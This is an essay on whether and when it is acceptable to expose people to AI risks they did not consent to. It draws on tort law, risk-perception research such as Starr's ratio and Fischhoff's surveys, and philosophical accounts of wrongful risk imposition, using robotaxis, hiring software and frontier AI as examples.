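In tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, a defendant who relies on "assumption of risk" must show that the injured person knew the facts that made a situation dangerous, knew that it was dangerous, understood the nature and extent of the danger, and voluntarily exposed herself to it. Traditionally, this defence bars any compensation, but many American courts now only reduce the award. A person may assume a risk expressly, by signing a waiver, or a court may infer this from her conduct, such as taking up hang gliding.

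These conditions are close to those of valid consent, and courts take them fairly seriously. Stein notes that courts generally refuse to enforce a waiver when the parties' bargaining power is so unequal that signing was not a free choice, and that they are especially hesitant to enforce waivers between employers and employees. By the same reasoning, a company would probably struggle to use a clause in its terms of service to excuse an injury to a job applicant.

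Stein thinks that early adopters of AI often meet one of the doctrine's conditions but not the other. They are eager to use AI, so they act voluntarily, but they rarely understand what could go wrong. In one fatal crash, a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Stein argues that if researchers discover such flaws only when something goes wrong, no one can expect users to have understood them. The doctrine would then protect almost no AI company if courts read it strictly, while a loose reading would leave most injured users without compensation.

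People may be able to consent to the risks of an AI system without understanding how it works. A patient can consent to an operation without understanding surgery, so long as she knows roughly how often it goes wrong. Stein accepts that experience, other users' accounts or trusted certificates could give users of AI a similar sense of the risk. A robotaxi's accident record might be enough for a passenger, but it would have to be recent, because a software update can change how every car in the fleet drives.

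Someone who meets all the conditions may still not have consented. Stein mentions a man who runs into a burning building to rescue a child. He knows the danger and faces it voluntarily, but he has given no permission to whoever carelessly started the fire. Courts disagree about whether such a person can recover compensation. The history of the car suggests that courts often use the doctrine to decide who should pay. Wisconsin courts once held that a passenger who noticed bad driving and did not protest had assumed the risk. They abandoned the rule in 1962, largely because drivers now had insurance, not because passengers had become less willing to ride.

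The doctrine is least useful for the people whose exposure is hardest to justify. A shopper who meets a stock-checking robot in a supermarket aisle chose to enter the shop, as Stein says, but it is less clear that she chose to encounter the robot. The pedestrian and the applicant had even less choice about their exposure.

### A group that consents for others

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on society and proposed that its subjects should give informed consent. They knew that engineers could not ask everyone, so, as van de Poel reports, they accepted consent by proxy when two conditions hold. The engineers must have widely shared, in understandable form, the information a rational person would need. A group representing many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to risk must also have agreed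 on their behalf.

This is the most promising substitute because it gives the exposed people a say before the exposure begins. A panel of cyclists and pedestrians could question a robotaxi company about its accident record, ask for lower speeds near schools, and refuse consent if the answers were bad. It could also negotiate over the design, which no individual with a veto can do.

Van de Poel asks whether the group must agree unanimously. If it must, any one representative can veto the project. With twenty representatives, each 95% likely to agree, the chance of unanimity is about 36%, much the same as for the thousand people above. If a majority is enough, the project can go ahead even though some representatives, and the people they speak for, have refused. Van de Poel doubts that this is still informed consent. He thinks it may be justified as another way of respecting people's autonomy,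 and he bases his own conditions on that broader principle.

The group's authority is also doubtful. A relative may decide for an unconscious patient, but the cyclists are conscious and competent, and most of them never chose the panel. Being exposed to the same risk as someone else does not give a person the right to accept it for her. Panels of this kind also seldom have much power. Asveld describes European exercises in which laypeople learn about a technology and give their opinion, which experts may accept or ignore. A group that could bind everyone would need some public authority. Its decision would then be democratic authorisation, which is approval by a body that answers to the people exposed and binds those who disagree. That may be a good basis for imposing some risks, but it is different from consent.

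The comparison with an experiment has a weakness. Kroes (2015) points out in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that the experimenter in an ordinary experiment controls the system from outside. Nobody is outside a technology whose working depends on laws, institutions and the people who operate it. This affects consent because a research participant who changes her mind needs somebody who can end her exposure. A city that regrets admitting robotaxis can revoke their permits. But once people around the world have downloaded an AI model, no one can recall every copy, so a group that approved the release could not end its exposure by withdrawing approval.

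### Where consent still works

Consent still matters where people can give it. Spruit and colleagues defend it for consumers and workers, and Hansson, a critic of collective consent, also thought it might be possible for these two groups. Spruit and colleagues argue that whether consent is valid depends partly on the relationship between the person who imposes a risk and the person who bears it, including how dependent the risk bearer is, how closely the two deal with each other and whether they share interests. A customer who dislikes a company's chatbot can usually close it, but an employee whose manager asks her to accept AI monitoring may not dare to refuse, even if she knows the manager well.

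The best argument for consent is that people can accept or refuse parts of an exposure even when they cannot refuse the whole. A part is separable if the operator can identify a person before it begins, can leave her out while continuing with everyone else, and does not penalise her for refusing. For example, patients can refuse a depression-screening chatbot before a therapy appointment if they still get the appointment. Researchers can study AI persuasion on volunteers, and companies can ask before they scan someone's face or train a model on their conversations.

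Whether an exposure is separable depends partly on how the operator has designed it. Workday's customers can switch its scoring features on and off, so an employer could probably have a person read the applications of anyone who prefers that. An employer that doesn't offer this option cannot argue that consent was impossible. The law can also put pressure on designers. Illinois regulates the collection of face scans, and Stein reports that Sony therefore could not sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog uses a camera to recognise people.

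| AI use | What a person could refuse | What she could not refuse alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Using it, or letting the provider train on her conversations | Other people's use of it to deceive her |
| Smart speaker in a friend's home | Being recorded, if the friend tells her and switches it off | Recording by devices that nobody mentions |
| Hiring software | Scoring of her own application, if a person will read it instead | Scoring of the other candidates |
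| Robotaxi | Riding in it | Sharing the street with it |
| Frontier AI model | Using it | A catastrophe that it causes |

An alternative to being scored gives the applicant no real choice if the employer reads unscored applications last or assumes that people who avoid the software have something to hide. Even a fair alternative would remove only part of her risk, because the program would still rank her rivals. If it overrated one of them, she could lose the job to that person without ever being scored herself.

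## Do people demand more safety from risks they did not choose?

The risks that people already live with might show how much danger they will tolerate, though not what they have consented to. If people tolerate far more danger when they have chosen it, a robotaxi company might owe pedestrians a stricter safety standard than it owes its passengers. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

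### Preferences in the accident records

Starr used a revealed-preference method. For each of several activities, he used national records to calculate how often it killed people, and he estimated its benefit to people in dollars. He then plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for activities he considered voluntary and another for those he considered involuntary. He stated his two main assumptions, which were that accident records reveal consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide later decisions.

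On both curves, risk appeared to rise with roughly the third power of benefit, so people would put up with 2³ = 8 times as much risk from an activity worth twice as much to them. The voluntary curve lay about 1,000 times higher. If k is a constant, then

voluntary risk = 1,000 × k × benefit³, and

involuntary risk = k × benefit³.

The ratio is 1,000 however large the benefit is, so a regulator who knew what risk people accepted as passengers could divide it by 1,000 to find what they would accept as pedestrians, at least for the same benefit.

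Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis on the same data and got different curves. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Motor vehicles and commercial aviation are odd examples of involuntary risk, since most drivers would probably say they chose to drive and few people have to fly.

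Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards and let a computer fit the rest. Involuntary risk now rose with about the sixth power of benefit, and voluntary risk with about the 1.8th power. Curves that rise at such different rates must cross, so there can be no fixed ratio between them. Dividing one by the other shows how fast the ratio changes:

voluntary risk ÷ involuntary risk is proportional to benefit^1.8 ÷ benefit^6 = benefit^−4.2.

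Each doubling of the benefit therefore divides the ratio by 2^4.2, or about 18. If people accepted 1,000 times more voluntary than involuntary risk at some level of benefit, they would accept about 54 times more at twice that benefit and only 3 times more at four times the benefit. The curves would cross at a little over five times the benefit. Beyond that, they imply that people would tolerate more risk when they had not chosen it, which is hard to believe.

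Otway and Cohen did not believe in the new curves either. They had fitted them only to test Starr's, and they warned that with so few points, moving one could change the result a great deal. For example, Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how far national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen observed that the entire output of American electricity, gas and sanitary services came to only about $100 per person. On a third-power curve, a tenth of the benefit corresponds to a thousandth of the risk, so at the lower value electric power would have fallen on Starr's voluntary curve, eliminating the thousandfold gap for that point.

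Starr's third-power relationship between risk and benefit was also doubtful. He had found it in miners' wages too, where accident rates rose with roughly the cube of hourly pay. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work, the rest of the wage rose roughly in proportion to the risk.

Starr had also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, because nearly everyone took up driving as its dangers fell towards that level. But Americans' real incomes rose about fourfold over the same period, and many may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

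None of this shows that people treat chosen and unchosen risks alike. Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk played an important part in whether people accepted it. They objected to the number, which other writers had often repeated without Starr's qualifications.

### Asking people instead

In 1978 a team led by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and said how much risk would be acceptable from each. They generally considered current risks too high. That is a serious problem for revealed preferences, because accident records then show only the risks people put up with, including those they think excessive. The members also saw little connection between an activity's current risk and its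 benefit, though Starr had supposed that the two rose together. They did, however, accept more risk from activities they judged more beneficial.

The participants also rated the risks on nine features, including whether people took them voluntarily. These ratings were so correlated that two dimensions captured most of the variation, and those dimensions helped predict how much risk the participants would accept for a given benefit. The correlation makes it hard to tell how much voluntariness matters by itself, because people often also dread or cannot control the risks they have not chosen.

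Nuclear power and medical X-rays both expose people to radiation, but *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people dread nuclear power more than almost any other technology, while they often underestimate the risks of X-rays. The paper suggests that people associate reactors with nuclear weapons, but the difference could also be about consent or fairness. A patient normally agrees to an X-ray and benefits from it, whereas a reactor's neighbours may have agreed to nothing. Slovic's group later concluded that dread, the potential for catastrophe and unfairness might explain much of what looks like an aversion to involuntary risk. To separate these explanations, a researcher could describe the same hazard twice and change only whether the people exposed to it had chosen it.

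The questionnaire went to only 76 members of a civic organisation, who may not represent the American public, and they gave up nothing by answering as they did. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer works out at 6 per 100,000.

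### Airline safety for AI

Australians seem to want AI to be very safe. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of the 933 Australians in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. A passenger's risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Noetel, the University of Queensland psychologist who led the survey, puts the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, and 30,000 times higher based on AI experts' estimates.

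The article does not spell out the calculation, but the figures fit a comparison of expected deaths. Noetel cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Working backwards from the lower figure gives

4,000 × 150 = 600,000 deaths a year,

600,000 × 75 years = 45 million expected deaths by 2100, and

45 million ÷ 0.02 = 2.25 billion deaths if the catastrophe happens.

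The same calculation with 30,000 and 12% gives about 2.8 billion. Both multiples make sense if an AI catastrophe would kill, on average, roughly a quarter to a third of humanity. That is plausible, because forecasters often define such a catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and some mean human extinction.

The comparison is between a forecast for AI and a count of deaths from plane crashes. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on this scale, and the forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of six. Some newer estimates are far higher. UQ News (2026) reported that 272 experts, in a study by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. That is 2% a year rather than 2% over 75 years, and it would raise the gap from 4,000 to 300,000 in the same calculation. But the calculation would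 be valid only if these experts meant a catastrophe of the same size, and they were assessing 24 kinds of risk, including governance failure, which need not kill billions of people.

The size of the gap also depends on whether one counts deaths worldwide or the risk to one person. If AI killed an average of 600,000 of the world's 8 billion people a year, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 13,000. Someone who takes two flights a year has a 1 in 15 million chance of dying on one of them, so for her AI would be about 1,100 times as dangerous as flying. A yearly risk of 1 in 13,000 is lower than the average American's risk of dying on the roads, which is around 1 in 9,000. But road deaths happen a few at a time, while the AI figure is an average over 75 years for a disaster that would probably never happen but could kill billions of people at once.

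Noetel's comparison also assumes that the people who chose aviation as their standard were thinking about catastrophes, but some may have been thinking about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Their other answers suggest that many would accept less than airline safety for a large enough benefit. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the other half would accept it, many people who expect airline safety would tolerate a risk about 2,000 times the aviation level, by the calculation above. The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, which is still about 1,000 times the aviation level. Like the League members, these respondents seem to judge a risk partly by what they get for it.

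The survey is weaker evidence for a special standard for unchosen risks than it may seem, because airline passengers choose to fly. People who want AI to be as safe as an airliner are asking for the safety they get from a risk they chose. People also want different levels of safety from different risks they choose. NASA's limit for a single crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. That is about 110,000 times the risk of a commercial flight. Astronauts and airline passengers both choose their risk, so something else must explain the difference. Astronauts know a lot about the danger and think the mission is worth it, whereas a passenger flying to a meeting would be appalled by a 1 in 270 chance of dying.

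Attitudes to AI may also be changing too quickly for Starr's assumption that preferences last to hold. In a poll reported in the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said that AI's potential risks outweighed its potential benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. A regulator who based a standard on public opinion in 2024 might already have to tighten it.

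### Is it the choice that matters?

Even if people want more protection from risks they have not chosen, regulators should not necessarily provide it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people make many mistakes about risk and that policy should mostly be based on the actual danger. There is good evidence of such mistakes. In studies described by Slovic and colleagues, participants thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes, which newspapers cover far more than diabetes.

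Such mistakes can lead to deaths. *Risk Within Reason*, an essay on how society manages danger, argues that too little effort goes into reducing voluntary risks, such as those from cars and diet, and that people often give too much weight to improbable but striking risks. Suppose the same money could save ten people from a risk they chose, such as driving, or one person from a risk she did not choose. A regulator who applied Starr's ratio would save the one person, but it is not obvious that the ten people's choice to drive justifies letting them die.

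But experts make mistakes too. Slovic and colleagues describe a test where seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, but none of the ranges did. More importantly, wanting extra protection from unchosen risks is not a mistake about numbers. Someone could know exactly how many passengers and pedestrians robotaxis kill and still think pedestrians have a stronger claim to protection. A critical review of Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason* makes a broader version of this objection, charging that he almost always tries to reduce ethical questions to purely scientific ones.

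Sunstein argues that choice seems to matter because it stands in for other things, such as how hard the risk is to avoid, whether a person knows about it, and whether the people who bear it are treated fairly. These are matters of degree. A tourist can easily decide not to fly, while a saleswoman might have to find another job to avoid flying. This helps explain why Starr had trouble sorting activities into voluntary and involuntary.

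In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) compares two people who live beside the gates of a plant. A middle-aged worker lives there because the housing is cheap and he wants to avoid a stressful commute. A child lives next door to him because her parents could not afford to move when the plant opened. An official limit on the risk at the plant's boundary would treat them alike, but the child has the stronger complaint. Sunstein's account can explain why without valuing choice for its own sake, because the child's family cannot afford to avoid the risk and she gets much less out of living there.

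On the opposing view, choice matters in itself because people are entitled to decide which risks they take. A fair test needs a case where the other considerations are already met. Suppose a household sprays pesticide beside a neighbour's garden every Monday. They always tell her beforehand, she can avoid the small risk by closing a window, and they let her do the same beside their garden. She has asked them to stop, but they carry on. She still seems to have a complaint, because they are overriding her decision about her own home. The complaint is fairly minor, but it would be much more serious if she could not close the window or if they sprayed without telling her. So choice probably matters somewhat in itself, but much less than Starr's ratio implies.

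Sunstein's explanation may also depend on choice more than it first appears. Making a risk hard to avoid is bad partly because people lose money or time if they avoid it, but also because it takes the decision away from them. The second objection assumes that choice has value. Even so, his account is more useful to a regulator than a simple division into voluntary and involuntary risks, because it identifies what an operator could change.

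How much weight a preference for safety deserves depends on the reasons for it. People may want a strict standard for hiring software because applicants cannot avoid it or find out about it. Those would be good reasons even if most people had never thought about them. The case is weaker if people want a strict standard only because they have read about one spectacular failure, although their fear is unpleasant in itself and may point to a danger that the experts have missed.

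The two views lead to different advice for the employer. If Sunstein is right, telling applicants about the program and offering them an equally good human assessment would remove most of the objection to the scoring. If choice matters in itself, the employer should also ask before scoring anyone, even when refusing is easy. The views mostly agree about the robotaxi company. The pedestrian, who cannot avoid the cars, has a claim to more protection than the passenger. How much more depends partly on what she gains from the robotaxis, since she might be safer if they hit fewer people than the human drivers they replaced.

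## Is it wrong to put people at risk without their agreement?

Some risks seem plainly wrong to impose even if they cause no harm and the person exposed to them never finds out. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping friend's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the friend sleeps on and never learns what happened. It is hard to say what the friend could complain about. AI systems raise the same difficulty, since robotaxis usually pass pedestrians without touching them, and hiring software scores many people who never hear about it.

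Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that this looks like a violation of the friend's rights as well as bad behaviour. However much the man enjoyed the game, that could not justify it. A bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him, perhaps severely, although he hurt nobody.

Hiring software can create a similar case with lower stakes. Suppose a man applied for the same job as the applicant whom the program ranked too low. The employer had never tested the program, which misreads one CV in fifty. It read his correctly, he got the job, and he never learned that the program existed. Whether he has any complaint depends on what, if anything, is wrong with imposing a risk that does no harm.

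### Only the harm matters

One answer is that the successful applicant has no complaint, because nothing bad happened to him. He would have one if he had known about the program and spent weeks worrying about it. Maheshwari (2021) argues that risk is harmful only through consequences such as distress, which the applicant did not feel. The paper rejects the claim that a risk makes someone worse off simply by frustrating a preference or setting back an interest in autonomy.

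Steigleder summarises a further argument by the philosopher Stephen Perry that risks are not harms. Suppose about a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work fall seriously ill. Each man either has the characteristics that make the toxin dangerous to him or lacks them. The 25% figure describes the group, and people apply it to an individual only because they don't know whether he has those characteristics.

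This argument fits some hiring software very well. If the program always gives the same CV the same score, there was never a chance that it would misread the successful applicant's CV, and the figure of one in fifty describes the CVs as a whole. Perry nevertheless thinks that imposing a risk can infringe someone's rights. His reason is that people have a second-order interest in their most important interests staying unharmed.

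In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) also gives great weight to what actually happens. In one example, a man comes home at his usual time and flips the light switch in his hallway. Through an extraordinary series of coincidences, this causes a flash of electricity next door that badly burns his neighbour. Nobody could have predicted it, and the man is not at fault. Thomson still holds that he ought not to have flipped the switch, and that he infringed his neighbour's claim not to be harmed. By the same reasoning, an employer that does not harm an applicant has not infringed the applicant's claim not to be harmed, however carelessly it chose its software.

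But people have to decide what to do before they know what will happen. Hansson imagines an engineer who lets a very heavy load cross an unreinforced bridge, despite a 50% chance that it will collapse. If only results matter and the bridge holds, she acted rightly. That is hard to believe, and it doesn't help the next engineer decide what to do. Someone who thinks that only harm gives people a complaint can reply that the engineer was reckless and deserves blame, but wronged nobody. That reply is reasonable in the case of the employer and the man it hired, but much less convincing in the case of the sleeping friend, who would surely think, if he found out, that the man with the revolver had wronged him in particular.

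### The loss of safe options

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can wrong people by reducing their autonomy. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons explains the idea in a review for the online law journal Jotwell. Someone who lays a trap in a field takes away other people's option of walking there safely, even if they don't know about the trap and never step in it. Simons compares this with John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room voluntarily because he is enjoying a conversation, but isn't free to leave because the door is locked without his knowledge.

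The successful applicant also had fewer options than he thought. He believed he could apply and have his CV read accurately, but he could only apply and risk a misreading. This loss seems real but small, since he would probably have applied anyway.

The size of the man's loss depends on how one describes the risk. The program misreads one in fifty CVs on average, but it might misread one in five from people with foreign qualifications. If the man has a foreign degree, his risk would then be ten times the average. Oberdiek holds that whoever imposes a risk must describe it in its gravest form. A mining company must consider the risk to miners, and may not quote the lower risk to everyone who lives in coal country. Simons asks whether the company must also work out the risk to inattentive miners or to those already in poor health. The rule is vague, but it would at least stop an employer from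 quoting only the average when it knows that one group faces a much higher risk.

Simons also doubts that lost options are the real problem. A surgeon might accidentally leave a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any moment. Nothing the patient does will make the bleeding more likely. The patient has been wronged because she might die, and it seems roundabout to explain the wrong by saying that her choices have become less safe. An AI catastrophe that could kill people wherever they were and whatever they were doing would be more like the sponge than the trap.

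### Unchecked power

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars, slashed their tyres and waved guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use the case to argue that imposing some risks is wrong because it is a form of domination.

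Maheshwari and Nyholm take the idea of domination from republican political philosophy, especially from Philip Pettit. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. On Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that the companies testing self-driving cars in Arizona came close to dominating the residents. The companies had moved there from states with stricter rules, such as California, and no law required them to consult the residents.

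If this is right, the successful applicant has a complaint even though the program read his CV correctly. The employer could have used a much worse program, and he could not have objected because he did not know about it. He would have the same complaint if the program never made mistakes. But the complaint would weaken if an independent auditor had to approve the program and applicants could challenge their scores, even if the program still misread one CV in fifty. On Oberdiek's view, he regains the lost option only if the program gets more accurate or he can avoid it.

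Discrimination law places some limits on employers' power, as the Workday lawsuit shows, but an applicant who has never heard of the program can hardly use that law. Applicants who suspect that a program will read their CVs may fill them with phrases from the job advertisement to improve their chances. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe such behaviour as typical of domination, since people who depend on what someone else decides will try to stay in that person's favour.

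Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the objection that their account condemns too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at slight risk, at his own discretion and without asking them. They reply that this is a reason not to throw it, but that the benefits may outweigh it. Another objection is that the account misses some wrongful risks. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping dog is wrong, but not because it deprives the dog of political freedom. They accept that risks can be wrong for different reasons, which seems sensible and may apply to the sleeping friend as well. They would say that the man with the revolver briefly dominates his friend, but a simpler explanation is that he gambled with his friend's life for fun. Domination better explains what is wrong with the secret scoring, which is troubling mostly because one side decides everything.

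### The problem of paralysis

If people can be wronged by a risk that never harms them, they may have a right not to be put at risk. But an absolute right of this kind would forbid cooking as well as driving. In Smith's example, when a man makes toast, there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that his toaster will start a fire that kills his neighbour.

A right against risk would forbid an activity until everyone had waived it, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. This is worse than the problem with giving everyone a veto, because a veto stops an activity only if someone uses it. Robert Nozick raised the problem of paralysis in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by asking how small a chance of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. According to Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, many of the philosophers who took up the question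 doubted that people have any right against risk. But without such a right, it is harder to explain why the sleeping friend has a complaint and the toast-maker's neighbour does not. Other philosophers have therefore tried to make the right less demanding.

### A threshold

Perhaps the right covers only risks above a certain probability. Regulators often set such limits, but a philosopher who defends the right has to justify the number. Nozick pointed out that the natural-rights tradition forbids stealing even a penny or a pin. Hansson notes that a theory with no minimum for harm has no obvious basis for setting one for probability.

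Nozick also considered a limit that depends on how bad the harm is. An action would violate someone's rights if

probability of harm × severity of harm ≥ k,

where k is the same for every action. If death is 1,000 times as bad as a broken arm, people could impose a chance of a broken arm 1,000 times as high as the highest permitted chance of death. This is more plausible than a single probability for all harms, but it still faces two problems that Smith describes.

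The first concerns a more cautious game of roulette. Suppose that the threshold for death is 1 in 500,000, and that the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. If each has six chambers, the chance that he kills his friend is

1/100,000 × 1/6 = 1/600,000.

If a man aims a gun at his friend and the risk of killing him is below the threshold for acceptable risk, then by that standard he may pull the trigger. But he is still gambling with his friend's life, and a bystander would surely still be allowed to stop him.

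The other problem arises when someone spreads a risk over many people. A landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He can tip it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of swallowing a harmful amount. Or he can tip it into a river with a million people downstream, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If their risks are independent, the chance that he harms at least one of them is

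1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Under a threshold of 1 in 500,000, he may not use the pond but may use the river, even though using the river is far more likely to hurt someone. Companies that run popular AI systems are usually in the same position as the man when he uses the river. If bad medical advice from a chatbot with 100 million users killed one user in a million, each user's risk would be below the threshold, but about 100 users would die.

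Smith proposes to keep the threshold but measure risk by how much special explanation the harm would need. If the toaster killed the neighbour, people would ask how it happened, and the answer might involve faulty wiring or a gas leak. If the revolver killed the friend, nobody would need to ask, however many empty guns the man might have picked instead, because death is a normal outcome of roulette.

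This separates the two cases well, but it is harder to apply to AI. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random from the likely ones, so an occasional false answer may need no more explanation than a losing lottery ticket. That would make chatbots more like the revolver than the toaster, even if false answers were extremely rare. Smith allows that probability matters too, and it probably should here. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in a billion seems better than a machine that kills more often, even if each of the machine's failures has a special explanation.

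### A duty to compensate

The other common repair keeps the right but allows people to infringe it for good enough reasons, often on condition that they compensate the person they put at risk. The philosopher David McCarthy holds that every risk infringes a right, but that the right is weaker when the harm is less serious or less likely. The neighbour's right that nobody make toast would then be about a billionth as strong as her right not to be killed, and the man's wish for toast could outweigh it. Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for so little. If a preference for toast over bread can override it, calling it a right seems to add nothing.

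Suppose people had to pay others for the risk they impose, whether or not any harm follows. A man making toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour. If a life is worth $10 million and the risk is one in a billion, he owes his neighbour one cent for each piece of toast. He also owes something to everyone else the fire might reach, and calculating and delivering these payments would stop him from cooking almost as surely as a ban. A robotaxi company would have to identify every pedestrian its cars passed to pay each one a tiny sum, and many pedestrians would mind the tracking more than the risk.

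Alternatively, people could pay only if they cause harm. This is practical, and courts already order it. But the sleeping friend would get nothing, and no one can compensate the dead. A right not to be harmed could also fully explain the duty to pay, without any right against being put at risk.

Nozick thought compensation afterwards could sometimes replace consent that was impossible or very costly to get in advance. A company that cannot ask everyone its AI system affects might rely on this argument. But Nozick also saw that people may fear an injury even if they know someone will pay for it, that some injuries cannot be made good, and that the person who causes the harm may not have enough money to pay. With AI, the victims may also be impossible to find. An applicant whom an AI system misjudges cannot claim compensation for an error she does not know about, and often nobody else will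 know about it either.

Compensation may still be part of a reasonable compromise. Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities is often indefensible, and that a duty to compensate the people harmed can help justify allowing such activities. This works best when it is clear who was hurt and a company can pay for the harm, as with a cyclist's broken leg. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends a compatible limit, that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. A developer could insure against some chatbot mistakes, but no insurance could repair the deaths of a large part of humanity.

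### Hansson's fair exchange

Steigleder suggests that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm without sufficient reason and, within limits, a right to do things that put others at risk. This view doesn't forbid all risky actions, but it leaves open what counts as a sufficient reason. Hansson tries to answer that question by correcting a series of simpler rules.

He starts with the rule that a risk is acceptable if its benefits outweigh it. A polluting factory in Sweden could pass this test because its economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total health risk. But the people who live next to it bear all of that risk and get only a small share of the benefits, so the rule lets others take advantage of them.

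Hansson allows people to expose one another to the same risk if each of them benefits from the arrangement as a whole. A stricter rule would forbid exposing a person to a risk unless she herself gains more from it than she risks. That would protect the factory's neighbours, but it would also stop traffic, because neither a resident of Stockholm nor a particular stranger gains anything when the other drives past. Both do gain from an arrangement that lets them both drive, so Hansson's rule permits it.

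People also exchange different risks. Suppose a woman lives near a factory whose product she never uses, but a man far away does. He lives near a factory that makes something she uses. Each bears a small risk for the other's benefit, though they may never meet. To allow for such exchanges, which are often much more complicated, Hansson asks whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage.

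A system can benefit everyone and still be unfair. An upper class might live protected lives while a lower class does all the dangerous work. The system would still be to the workers' advantage if it left them slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires that the benefits be shared fairly. In his final version, people may put someone at risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

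The criterion keeps the right not to be put at risk but specifies when other considerations override it. It also requires a company that wants to put someone at risk to justify exposing that particular person, not just to show that the total benefits outweigh the total risks. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination. This seems useful, because a person could receive a fair share of the benefits while others keep the power to take it away whenever they like.

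### Are people in a fair exchange with AI developers?

Drivers are the easiest case because they endanger one another in much the same way, and nearly all of them gain from using the roads. Even a pedestrian who never drives gets deliveries and may one day need an ambulance. She could benefit similarly from a robotaxi company if she could afford its rides or if its cars made her street safer. But if the company served only a wealthy district and tested its cars in hers, she would be more like a neighbour of the Swedish factory.

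The applicant's position is worse because she does not expose the employer or the software company to any comparable risk, and the money saved goes to the employer. She might gain a little if the program evaluated applications that a busy recruiter would have ignored. But she benefits only if it evaluates them reasonably well, and an employer that has never tested the program cannot know whether it does.

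People in countries with no AI industry are even further from the kind of exchange that drivers have. They may be exposed to foreign chatbots' mistakes, to persuasion by foreign programs, and to any catastrophe that a frontier developer causes. The companies' profits, the taxes and most of the wages go to other countries, and their own governments may have little influence over the companies.

Developers can reply that these people share in AI's wider benefits. A farmer far from any AI company might use a chatbot to translate a letter or ask about a sick animal, and she might one day take a medicine AI helped discover. Hansson's criterion allows her to accept one kind of risk in return for a different kind of benefit, even if she develops no AI herself.

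Oberdiek extends this reasoning to defend his own test of permissible risk, a form of contractualism, against the charge that it would forbid too much. He argues that even Amish farmers who reject modern transport benefit from a general permission to impose risks as great as those of transport, because they impose risks of their own. Simons finds the reply promising but worries that it relies on adding up benefits across different people, which Oberdiek rejects elsewhere.

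Much depends on what counts as part of the system. If it includes all of modern technology, almost everyone gains from it, and almost any single risk could be defended by citing the benefits of vaccines and electric light, but if it includes only one hiring program, hardly any applicant gains enough to justify the risk. A reasonable test is whether people could have the benefit without the risk. In Hansson's example, the woman can't have the product she uses unless somebody lives with the emissions from making it. But the applicant could have translation software and new medicines without any employer scoring her in secret, so those benefits do little to justify the scoring.

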